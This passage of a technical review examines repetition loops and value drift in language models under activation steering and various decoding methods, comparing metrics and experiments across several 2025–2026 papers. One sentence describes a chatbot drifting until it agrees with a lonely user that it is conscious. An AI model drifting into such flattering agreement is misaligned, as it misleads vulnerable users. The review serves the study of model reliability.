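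Repetition depended more on what the model had just said. Kim and colleagues made the models say "purple", a word that hadn't come up in the conversation, and counted how often they used it in the next 20 seconds. After 32 insertions, "purple" made up 28% of PersonaPlex's words, while in Moshi it stayed below 10%, so self-reinforcement differs considerably even between similar models.

The repairs confirm that the failures are at least partly separate. On the recorded conversations, keeping the first cache entry removed gibberish from all 40 Moshi runs and reduced the number with prolonged silence from 40 to 13. Penalising recently used words removed all repetition, but gibberish still occurred in all 40 runs and silence in 37. Anyone measuring only repetition would have concluded that the penalty had fixed the problem. Keeping the first entry also reduced the number of runs with repetition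 from 26 to 4, so the two causes overlap.

The onset times don't apply to text chatbots, which don't produce tokens while they wait for the user. Silence and gibberish still need separate checks, because a fix that removes one symptom can leave the others.

### Leaving the default persona

*The Assistant Axis* tracks long conversations through the model's activations instead of its text. The axis is a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. Projecting a reply's activations onto this direction measures how close the model is to its default. The projection moved away from the default in therapy-like and philosophical conversations but changed little in coding.

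Repetition counts would probably rank the same conversations differently than a measure of drift would. A coding assistant that revises a long file repeats itself without drifting, while a chatbot can drift far without repeating itself, for example by slowly coming to agree with a lonely user that it is conscious.

The projection requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It also measures distance from one persona, so a model could stay close to its default while repeating the same polite sentence in every reply.

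In an unsteered chat, a rising repetition count is therefore evidence about the chatbot's wording, not its persona. If the count rises more than the growing history can explain, the chatbot is reusing its own text more than before. It may be stuck, or it may have a good reason to repeat itself. Changing the subject is an easy way to find out, because a chatbot that is stuck will tend to carry the old wording into the new subject, while one with a good reason should drop it.

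## Tests of steering over ten and twenty turns

Herbster and colleagues steered their models in only one direction, towards honesty or compassion. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, steered models in both directions between pairs of values that can each be reasonable. They found that steering one way could leave a conversation fluent, while steering equally strongly the other way made the model repeat itself in loops.

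In five of the ten scenarios, the assistant can lean towards self-direction or security. In one of these, a simulated user asks whether to leave a stable job for more independent but less predictable work. The other five scenarios set universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power (influence and advantage for one's own side). The assistants were Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and Gemma 4 31B played the user.

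The experiment had seven conditions. In the baseline, the researchers did not steer the assistant and the user did not argue for any value. In two others, the user argued for a value but the researchers did not steer the assistant. In the remaining four, the researchers steered the assistant towards one value while the user argued for the same value or the opposite one. Across four steering methods and five random seeds, the experiment produced 2,850 conversations of ten turns each.

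Two of the methods use prompts. A fixed system prompt specifies which value the assistant should emphasise, and an adaptive version adds a reminder whenever a judge model detects drift in the last reply. The other two methods change activations. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) steers uniformly, while its "soft" form, SCAA, steers less when the activations already point in the intended direction.

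### One direction stays fluent and the other loops

Steering Qwen3-14B towards security with CAA raised its sentence reuse rate from 0.09 to 0.74 when the user also favoured security, and to 0.69 when the user favoured self-direction. Coherence fell from 83.5 to 25.0 and 21.5 respectively. Steering towards self-direction at the same strength left the reuse rate at 0.09 and coherence at 86 or above.

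The table gives results for several combinations of model and value. Each range covers the two kinds of user.

| Model and target value | Coherence, unsteered | Coherence, CAA | Coherence, SCAA | Reuse, unsteered | Reuse, CAA | Reuse, SCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, security | 83.5 | 21.5–25.0 | 35.2–46.3 | 0.09 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.32–0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B, self-direction | 83.5 | 86.0–87.7 | 80.7–84.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07–0.08 |
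| Llama-3.1-8B, security | 92.9 | 28.4–28.5 | 60.7–74.1 | 0.03 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, universalism | 93.0 | 23.1–24.5 | 78.2–79.4 | 0.11 | 0.33–0.40 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, security | 93.1 | 77.8–79.3 | 84.2–87.0 | 0.02 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, universalism | 92.6 | 63.0–68.1 | 81.6–86.9 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.11–0.12 |

Activation steering caused the loops in this experiment. When the user was insistent but the model was not steered, coherence fell by at most five points and no model's reuse rate rose above 0.17.

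A researcher can't predict from a model's preferences which steering direction will cause loops, and so has to test both. Without steering, the models tended to favour self-direction and universalism. The breakdown under steering towards security fits the idea that loops occur when steering opposes a model's preferences, but both Llama models also broke down when steered towards universalism and stayed fairly fluent when steered towards power.

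### Loops that sentence reuse misses

Liscio and colleagues measured repetition only by sentence reuse and didn't count n-grams. The reuse rate compares each sentence with earlier turns, so a new loop doesn't raise the rate in the turn where it first appears, however long the loop runs.

They print a conversation with Llama-3.1-70B that shows the problem. The steering pushed the model towards security while the user argued for independence. The model gave readable advice for four turns, then began repeating "lack of" in its fifth reply and didn't stop. The loop contains no full stop, so software that splits text into sentences would probably treat hundreds of repeats as one sentence. If no sentence in the reply resembled an earlier one, the reuse rate would be 0, even though seq-rep-4 would be close to 1. If the next reply contained only the same loop, its reuse rate would be 1.00.

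The reuse rate can miss much of a decline in coherence. In that condition, Llama-3.1-70B had an average reuse rate of 0.03, compared with 0.02 without steering, while its average coherence fell from 93.1 to 77.8. Liscio and colleagues describe the trends in reuse as consistent with those in coherence, which is true for Qwen3-14B but not for Llama-3.1-70B in this condition.

Responses with the same reuse rate can also differ widely in coherence. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B towards universalism and the user argued for power, adaptive prompting and CAA both gave a reuse rate of 0.20, but coherence was 92.8 with adaptive prompting and 63.0 with CAA.

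The first reply has no earlier turn to match, so a ten-turn average that includes it can't exceed 0.90. If the 0.74 for Qwen3-14B includes the first reply, the other nine averaged about 0.82.

A phrase count might have given some warning in the printed conversation. The third and fourth replies both contain "it may be better for you to take the alternative job", which has eight 4-grams, so cross-turn repetition would have risen before the loop began. One selected example can't show how often such a warning appears, and a fluent model may also repeat its advice.

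### Stronger steering and the adaptive version

Coherence can break down suddenly as the steering coefficient, α, rises. The next table gives coherence when the model is steered towards security and the user also favours it.

| Model | Method | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | CAA | 45.7 | 25.0 | – | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | SCAA | 52.8 | 46.3 | – | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAA | – | 90.3 | 28.5 | 11.6 |
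| Llama-3.1-8B | SCAA | – | 91.0 | 74.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | CAA | – | 92.7 | 79.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | SCAA | – | 92.7 | 84.2 | 54.5 |

Raising α from 3 to 4 under CAA made Llama-3.1-8B, which had been fluent, repeat itself in loops, so a researcher who tested only α = 3 would have judged the method safe. Raising α from 4 to 5 made the text even worse but barely changed the model's values.

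SCAA delays the breakdown without preventing it. Its effective coefficient is

α′ = α × σ(−p)

where p measures how far the activation already points along the steering vector, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With α = 4, the effective coefficient is about 0.5 when p = 2, exactly 2 when p = 0, and about 3.5 when p = −2.

SCAA therefore always steers less than CAA at the same α, so its advantage could come from adapting to the conversation or just from weaker steering. The table fits the second explanation, because SCAA at α = 5 was about as coherent as one would expect CAA to be at an α between 2 and 3 for Qwen3-14B, between 3 and 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, and between 4 and 5 for Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers could have isolated the benefit of adapting by running CAA at SCAA's average effective strength.

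### False stability and silent drift

Liscio and colleagues tracked values with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to estimate from a model's activations which values a text expresses. At each turn, they subtracted the score for one value from the score for its opposite. They also averaged how much this difference changed from one turn to the next. A low average should indicate that the expressed values are stable.

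CAA had the lowest average change in probe score overall, but mostly in conditions where the model's output had broken down. In the four conditions where Llama-3.1-8B looped under CAA, the average change was 0.13 to 0.20, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other methods. The probe score is computed from the activation at the last token of each reply. If every reply ends in the middle of the same loop, the activation and the score barely change, so a collapsed model looks like one with steady values.

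The probe also gives looping text an ordinary score. In the printed Llama-3.1-70B conversation, the "lack of" reply scored 0.87 in favour of self-direction, the same as the sensible first reply. Excluding low-coherence replies before calculating stability would avoid this error. *The Assistant Axis* also tracks conversations through activations, so its measure may need the same check.

The prompted models failed in the opposite way, by staying fluent while their values reverted. In one condition, the system prompt favoured self-direction and the user argued for security. Qwen3-14B's score for self-direction over security was 2.10 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 on later turns. Its coherence (81.8) and reuse rate (0.10) were close to the unsteered figures.

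When both the system prompt and the user favoured power, Llama-3.1-8B moved towards power for three or four turns, then drifted back and favoured universalism by turn 7. Its reuse rate was 0.12, compared with 0.11 without steering. Repetition counts would probably not detect this reversal, because the model was expressing a different value in new sentences.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The probes measured power least accurately of the four values in the experiment, and their power scores had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.30 with the annotations. Nobody checked the probe's scores for these conversations against human judgement.

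### Twenty turns with a cleaner vector

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested conversations twice as long and also found that the effect of prompts faded while steering degraded the text. They propose that steering does this partly because the vector contains more than the intended concept. For example, if most of the examples used to build a vector for islands are travel writing, the vector will also push the model towards travel writing.

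Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), tries to remove the unwanted part. It calculates the vector as

v = P(μ − μ_G)

where μ is the average activation for the target concept and μ_G is the average over all the concepts' averages. P keeps only certain directions, the leading eigenvectors of

S − r × S̄

S describes how the activations for the target concept spread around μ_G, S̄ is the average of the same quantity for the other concepts, and r sets how heavily to penalise shared variation. The method keeps a direction if activations for the target concept vary along it much more than those for the other concepts.

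The 20-turn test used Qwen3-8B and five concepts, including islands, mathematics and textures. Each method produced 30 conversations, with at most 300 tokens per reply. The user's follow-up messages were the same for every method, so they can't account for differences between methods. Decoding was greedy with no repetition penalty, which makes loops more likely. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and for presence of the concept, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both.

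The table compares the first three turns with the last three. Linear-AcT is a steering method that rescales and shifts activations instead of adding one fixed vector.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
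| Unsteered | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With CAA, replies expressed the concept just as often at the end as at the beginning, but by the end nearly all of them were no longer fluent. With the system prompt, every reply stayed fluent, but the concept faded. The combined score alone would not show this difference, because it fell by 20 to 26 points for both methods.

Xenos and colleagues attribute CAA's decline to repetition loops, but they don't report a repetition count. The judge could give a fluency score of 0 to either repetitive or incomprehensible text, so loops and gibberish are hard to distinguish in the scores. CCS's fluency also fell, from 98% to 83%, so CCS reduced the loss of fluency but didn't prevent it.

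To test the idea of a contaminated vector, they built two sets of examples for ten concepts, one with a normal mix of topics and one deliberately skewed so that about 90% came from a single topic. In the skewed set, a vector calculated without the projection P had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The CCS vector had a similarity of only 0.07 and kept 88% of its score.

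This is convincing evidence that contamination makes steering worse and that CCS removes much of it. But the test scored single replies on a combination of fluency, presence of the concept and relevance to the instruction, so it doesn't show that contamination causes loops in long conversations.

CCS's advantage may come partly from weaker steering. Xenos and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length and choose it separately for each method and concept. In their single-turn tests, the best strength for CAA was 0.9 or 1.0 on four of the five concepts, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for CCS. If the long conversations used similar settings, CAA was adding a vector about as long as the activation. A cleaner vector may prevent loops mainly because it works at a lower strength. Running both methods at equal strength would test this.

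Choosing the steering strength from first-turn results is also risky for a long conversation, because a strength that damages only a few first replies may do much more harm once those replies are part of the context. Herbster and colleagues likewise based their settings on single-turn results.

### Repetition by layer and strength

The layer at which the software adds the vector also matters. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) switched Qwen3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) between English and Chinese or Spanish by steering one layer at a time at strengths from 0 to 30. The study measured the share of repeated n-grams for each combination of layer and strength, across 1.26 million outputs.

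Steering at the last layer was the most likely to cause loops in both models. In Qwen3.5-2B, steering at layers 17 to 23 could switch the output from English to Chinese without much repetition. At layer 17 with a strength of 3, 95% of the characters were Chinese and the repetition rate was 0.04. Steering at the last layer with a strength of 0.5 produced 98% Chinese characters and a similar repetition rate. Srivastav's description of final layers as consistently collapsing is therefore too strong, though steering there seems to work only at low strengths.

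Srivastav also measured the size of the change relative to the original activation. The settings that worked well changed the activation by about 0.1 to 0.4 of its length, and complete collapse occurred when the change was far larger than the activation. This ratio is the same as the strength in the CCS experiments, where CAA often needed 0.9 or more. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ.

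The sample outputs are only a few dozen words long, so the maps may show only loops that start almost immediately. Steering strength was also relative to the gap between the two languages at each layer, so the same setting can mean a larger push at one layer than at another. The final layer may be more fragile, or the push there may have been larger.

The results may still be relevant to the Llama breakdowns. Liscio and colleagues seem to have steered at the layer where their probe worked best, which was layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 76 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. The best layer for reading a value may not be a safe layer for changing it. But Qwen3-14B had the highest reuse rates with steering at layer 24 of 40, so late layers can't fully explain the repetition.

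### Why constant steering might set off loops

A common explanation is that steering pushes activations outside their usual range, where the later layers can't process them properly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes, as part of its theory, that stronger steering moves activations further from this range and makes the output less reliable. The coefficient sweeps are consistent with this explanation, but also with almost any other in which more steering does more harm.

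In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) varied the share of tokens they steered, choosing the tokens at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxic language that steering every token did. In Gemma-2 2B, the share of repeated 3-grams and 4-grams rose as they steered more tokens.

Repetition fell sharply when Eshraghi and colleagues used measures that kept activations closer to normal. But they applied a repetition penalty at the same time, which makes repeated tokens less likely regardless of the activations. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the activations.

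The length of the activation alone doesn't explain the damage. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two methods that leave the length unchanged and finds that they still affect the output differently. The size of the push alone doesn't explain the damage either. CAA adds a vector for one value and subtracts the same vector for the other, so both pushes are equally large, yet often only one causes loops. If the damage occurs because the activation leaves its usual range, the edge of that range must be closer in some directions than in others.

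This explanation also leaves the timing mostly unexplained. A constant vector steers about as strongly on turn 20 as on turn 1, but CAA's fluency fell from 65% to 13% over the conversation. Something must build up, and the two candidates are the cache and the text.

If the software keeps the cache from turn to turn, the entries for earlier replies still contain the effects of steering. Each new token attends to those entries and is also steered directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that small changes can accumulate in this way into "oversteering". Its alternative edits the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, and doesn't modify later activations. This removes both the repeated steering and any build-up, so if the text improved, that wouldn't show which of the two had damaged it.

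Xenos and colleagues also mention persistent caching when they describe how the other methods degrade. But they don't compare it with a cache recomputed without steering, so their experiment doesn't test the cache's role. Caching is a hard way to explain the Llama breakdowns, because steering at layer 30 of 32 affects cached entries only in the layers above it, so errors have few layers in which to accumulate.

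Feedback through the text has better support, though mostly from models without steering. Earlier copies of a phrase make another copy more likely, and deleting the copies from the cache usually ends a loop. Steering could start the repetition and the context could then sustain it, which would explain why the damage grows over a conversation while the steering strength stays constant. It can't explain loops in a first reply, where there is no earlier reply to copy.

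Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time after a steered conversation has begun to loop:

| Change before the next reply | If activations out of range are the cause | If the steered cache is the cause | If the earlier text is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop steering, keep the text and cache | Loops stop | Loops continue | Loops continue |
| Stop steering, recompute the cache from the text | Loops stop | Loops stop | Loops continue |
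| Keep steering, replace earlier replies with clean ones and recompute the cache without steering | Loops continue | Loops stop at first | Loops stop at first |

The story-writing experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closest to the second row, since degenerate passages led to more degenerate passages even without steering. While steering continued, rejecting flagged candidates before they entered the story's context cut the number of degenerate passages to between a third and a half of what it was without the filter, even in runs of 8,464 passages. Part of that drop comes from the filter removing bad text, and nobody has run the equivalent test in a chat.

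## Comparing decoding methods by repetition

Changing the decoding rule can start or stop loops even if the model stays the same. Researchers have ranked decoding methods by their repetition scores since 2019, but a method can also get a low score by blocking the repeated text that the score counts.

### One word, ten methods

Suppose a chatbot has opened three replies with "That sounds incredibly hard" and has just written "That sounds incredibly" again. For simplicity, each word is one token. The model gives "hard" a probability of 60%, "tough" 25%, "unfair" 10% and "green", which makes no sense here, 5%. Of these four words, only "hard" has occurred before.

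Greedy decoding writes "hard". Temperature, T, works on the logits, the raw scores z that the model converts into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(w) / T)

Nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, drops the rest and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, it keeps "hard", "tough" and "unfair".

Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already occurred. The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, and the frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each earlier use. The repetition penalty, θ, divides or multiplies instead:

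z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z × θ if z < 0

N-gram blocking gives a probability of zero to any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text.

DRY penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has occurred before. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, give the formula:

z′ = z − λ × b^(m − a) if m ≥ a

Here m is the number of tokens just before the current position that match the earlier passage, and a is the length of the shortest match that is penalized. With the usual settings (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75, a = 2), the penalty is 1.4 for a match of three tokens and 23 for a match of eight, which is practically a ban.

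Contrastive search, from Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, takes the k most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

score = (1 − α) × p(v) − α × s(v)

The term s(v) is the highest cosine similarity between the model's internal representation of v and that of any earlier token. If the similarities are 0.95 for "hard", 0.60 for "tough" and 0.55 for "unfair", then with α = 0.6 the scores are −0.33, −0.26 and −0.29, so the method picks "tough". With k = 4, "green" would also be a candidate, and a similarity of 0.40 would give it the highest score, −0.22.

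The table assumes that "hard" has a logit of 10.

| Method | hard | tough | unfair | green | Checks earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | No |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Temperature 0.6 | 77% | 18% | 4% | 1% | No |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 63% | 26% | 11% | 0 | No |
| Repetition penalty 1.3 | 13% | 54% | 22% | 11% | If its window reaches them |
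| Presence penalty 1 | 36% | 40% | 16% | 8% | If its window reaches them |
| Frequency penalty 0.5 | 25% | 47% | 19% | 9% | If its window reaches them |
| 4-gram blocking | 0 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | If its window reaches them |
| DRY | 27% | 46% | 18% | 9% | If its window reaches them |
| Contrastive search, k = 3 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The penalties make "green" more likely, because the probability taken from "hard" goes to all the other words. Adding nucleus sampling doesn't always exclude "green". After the repetition penalty, the three sensible words have only 89% of the probability, so a 90% cutoff keeps "green".

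Adding the same number to every logit also changes the repetition penalty's effect, even though it leaves the probabilities before the penalty unchanged. If every logit were 8 lower, so that "hard" had a logit of 2 instead of 10, the same penalty would leave "hard" at 49% instead of 13%. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) tested such shifts on five models. At a penalty of 1.3, the shifts changed 58% to 96% of the tokens under greedy decoding. The same penalty can therefore be mild on one model and severe on another.

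### How far back each method looks

Greedy decoding, temperature sampling and nucleus sampling choose each token using only the model's current next-token probabilities. Earlier replies influence those probabilities, so changing the temperature can affect repetition across turns, but these methods can't specifically penalize a phrase that appeared in an earlier turn.

Software settings determine how much earlier text the penalties, blocking and DRY take into account. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that the penalties in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, cover only the last 64 tokens by default. This default can break a short loop inside a reply. But if a chatbot's replies are 400 tokens long, the previous opening is outside the window when the next reply begins, so the penalty can't stop the chatbot from reusing it. Weidmann and colleagues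 gave DRY a window of 1,024 tokens, enough for about two such replies. Contrastive search compares each candidate with the whole context.

A long window also has drawbacks. It can include the user's messages, so the method discourages names and phrases that a good reply should reuse. A frequency penalty also grows as the conversation gets longer. At 0.5 per use, a word that has occurred 40 times loses 20 from its logit, which could make even "the" almost impossible to write. *LZ Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 and a temperature of zero, the model repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to repeating another.

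### Early rankings beside human text

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. They also calculated HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities and is higher when generated text is harder to tell from human text.

| Method | Repetitive texts | HUSE |
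|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 73.66% | – |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 0.67 |

Plain sampling had the least repetition, but its text was often incoherent. The human repetition rate is a better target than zero, but coming close to it doesn't ensure coherent text, because plain sampling was about as close as nucleus sampling.

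Su and colleagues measured seq-rep-4 on Wikipedia continuations of 128 tokens. Human text scored 0.28%, while an ordinarily trained GPT-2 scored 62.05% with greedy decoding, 0.43% with nucleus sampling and 32.44% with contrastive search. Contrastive search did poorly because the model's representations of different tokens were nearly all alike. If "hard" and "tough" had similarities of 0.97 and 0.95, the penalty would barely separate them and contrastive search would choose "hard" again. With a model trained to make the representations more distinct, contrastive search scored 0.31%, and human graders rated its text more fluent than text from nucleus sampling (3.57 against 3.34 on average, with human text at 3.71).

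The absolute scores aren't comparable between papers. Greedy decoding had a seq-rep-4 of 62% here but 33% in the experiments of Li and colleagues, although both experiments used GPT-2 models trained on the same Wikipedia dataset.

### Reasoning models and loops with no exit

According to Ginart and colleagues, greedy decoding causes fewer problems in recent chat models, many of which no longer need a penalty even when decoded greedily. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can still loop often at low temperature. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of its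 answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

Higher temperatures removed most of the loops. Most developers of these models therefore advise against very low temperatures, and Ginart and colleagues report that the usual recommendation for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ is 0.5 to 0.7 or higher. But Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. At high temperature, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's output, no longer looped but still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B, so it was probably still making less progress per step.

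Nucleus sampling, which performed best in the 2019 comparison, can make a loop permanent. If repetition has raised the next token's probability to 92%, a cut at p = 0.9 removes every alternative and the token becomes certain. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They repeated passages up to 200 times in the input of 11 models and calculated the chance of leaving the loop at each token. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, compared with none under plain sampling.

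A presence penalty of 1 left most passages locked in 10 of the 11 models. It subtracts the same amount no matter how often a phrase recurs, so it only raises the probability needed for a lock from 90% to about 96%. A frequency penalty over the full context grew with each repetition and eventually unlocked every passage.

Even when a model can escape a loop, its chance of doing so may be so small that it reaches the length limit first. At a temperature of 0.6 without nucleus sampling, 53 of 360 lists, tables and other structured outputs from Qwen3-4B looped until the limit, compared with 59 under the recommended settings.

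DRY is less effective in structured text because, to protect formatting, it stops matching at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. If "You are not alone." repeats on separate lines, the match can't grow beyond four tokens, so the penalty never exceeds 2.45, however many times the line appears. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between these characters.

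One remedy adds a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 looped until they reached the length limit under the default settings, 150 did so with DRY, and none did with both DRY and this penalty.

### Meena's filter for repeated replies

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* addresses cross-turn repetition in the chatbot Meena by filtering complete replies. The base version drew 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 0.88 and sent the most probable one. Crowdworkers chatted with it for 14 to 28 turns, counting both sides, and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The percentages of sensible and specific replies averaged 72%, compared with 86% for people.

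About a third of these conversations contained repetition, some of it blatant. In one, a user asked whether the chatbot was lying, and it answered, "I'd love to go to Japan too." It gave almost the same answer to the next three messages. In another, it ended joke after joke with "outstanding in his field", including one about a mouse in a bag.

The developers first changed the sampling to draw from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 1, which raised the score to 74%. The rule against candidates that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier turn then seemed to stop most of the repetition, and the score rose to 79%.

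A filter on complete replies has an advantage over token penalties because it leaves short, ordinary phrases alone. The rating is good evidence because crowdworkers judged sense and specificity, which the rule didn't directly control. But the final version also filtered sensitive or toxic replies, which may account for part of the last five points.

### When a method forbids what the metric counts

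If the software forbids any 4-gram from occurring twice in a reply, seq-rep-4 is always zero. If the ban covers the whole conversation, cross-turn 4-gram repetition is zero too. A zero then shows that the ban works, but not whether the model is stuck.

In an invented example, a chatbot with no ban on repeated n-grams writes "You are not alone" four times in a row, for a seq-rep-4 of 0.69. With a ban, it writes "You are not alone. You are not by yourself. You aren't on your own. You are never alone." This scores 0, although the chatbot still makes the same point four times. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that an n-gram rule can stop exact copying without reducing repetition of meaning.

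The model can also avoid the ban by misspelling a word or building it from different tokens. If the software bans the token "alone", the model may write "alonee", or form "alone" from the tokens "al" and "one". In the second case the reader sees the same loop, but it can't be detected by counting repeated tokens.

A ban can do worse damage when repetition is necessary. For example, a user might ask a supportive chatbot to repeat a helpline number, 5550142, that it gave earlier. If each digit is a token and the ban covers earlier turns, the chatbot can write "555" but not the "0" that follows, so it gives a wrong number. DRY can cause similar errors. In Chen and Wang's tests, the success rate when users asked for exact repetition fell from over 90% to about 10%.

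Weidmann and colleagues measured repetition in Llama-3-70B and tested its general knowledge with MMLU and its school-level maths with GSM8K. Their repetition score is the share of tokens that extend a match of at least four tokens with earlier text.

| Method | Repetition | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 8.8% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 6.5% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| N-gram blocking | 3.5% | 71.4% | 81.2% |
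| DRY | 4.2% | 79.1% | 92.0% |

N-gram blocking has the lowest repetition score but loses 11 points in maths. A strict ban on 4-grams should have brought its repetition score to zero, so the software probably blocked only runs longer than the four tokens given in the paper's settings.

The same objection applies to DRY, because the repetition score counts the same event that DRY penalises. The human evaluation is more independent. On output from a smaller Qwen model, judges rated DRY better at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons, rated the uncontrolled text better in 7%, and called the rest a tie. They saw no clear difference in fluency.

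Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points in two smaller models, which casts doubt on the claim that it is safe to leave on by default. They attribute the drop to DRY penalising repeated sequences as short as three tokens, since mathematical working constantly reuses expressions. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the model, so it makes sense to test DRY on the model and task it will be used for.

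A model can stop looping and still omit or duplicate requested items. With DRY plus the paper's new penalty, the number of Qwen3-4B outputs that looped to the limit fell from 59 to zero. But the model still produced only 38% of the requested items, compared with 34% under the default settings, and 15% of the items it produced were duplicates.

Repetition scores are still useful for comparing decoding methods despite these problems. A study can add a measure that the method doesn't directly control. For 4-gram blocking, that could be the sentence reuse rate, the number of spelling mistakes or a coherence rating. The software can also record the probability of each blocked token before it is removed. If the model keeps assigning a blocked token a probability of 95%, it is still stuck in the repetition, even though the visible text has changed.

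Comparisons must also account for quality. A researcher can adjust the strength of each method until the coherence ratings match and then compare repetition, or match repetition and compare quality. Hollows used the second approach with two forms of the repetition penalty. On some models, the gentler form couldn't reduce repetition as much as the standard one at any strength tested, which a comparison at a single setting would have missed. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) likewise tests each method over a range of settings and finds that the coherence of sampled text changes drastically with the setting.

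### Why steering tests need fixed decoding settings

Differences in decoding are easy to mistake for effects of steering. Weidmann and colleagues tested two small models without steering and found that repetition rose from 10.6% to 13.6% when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 and added nucleus sampling at 0.9. If two equally good steering methods were compared, one with each set of settings, the one with the lower temperature and nucleus sampling would look about a quarter more repetitive.

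Herbster and colleagues steered a Llama model, for which typical settings are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Chen and Wang list these as the developers' recommendation for Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose steering raises the probability of each token in a repeated ten-token phrase from 70% to 80%, with only one alternative each time. The effect on the chance of another full copy depends heavily on the decoding:

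| Decoding | Before steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3% | 11% |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.9 | 11% | 100% |

Both rows use the same steering. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 before the cut leaves any token with a probability above about 79% as the only candidate, so modest steering can turn an occasional repeat into a certain one.

Every steering method and the unsteered baseline should therefore use the same settings, including any penalties, their windows and the maximum reply length. In self-play, the copy that plays the user should use them too, because its repeated phrases also enter the context. A strong penalty is a poor choice even if applied uniformly, because it can hide the loops the experiment is meant to detect.

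Fixed settings make a comparison fair, but the ranking may hold only for those settings. A method that keeps token probabilities just below the point where truncation leaves only one token to choose could look much better than one that pushes them just above it, although the two would perform similarly under plain sampling, which has no truncation. Repeating the test with plain sampling would show whether the gap comes mainly from how the methods change the probabilities or from the truncation.
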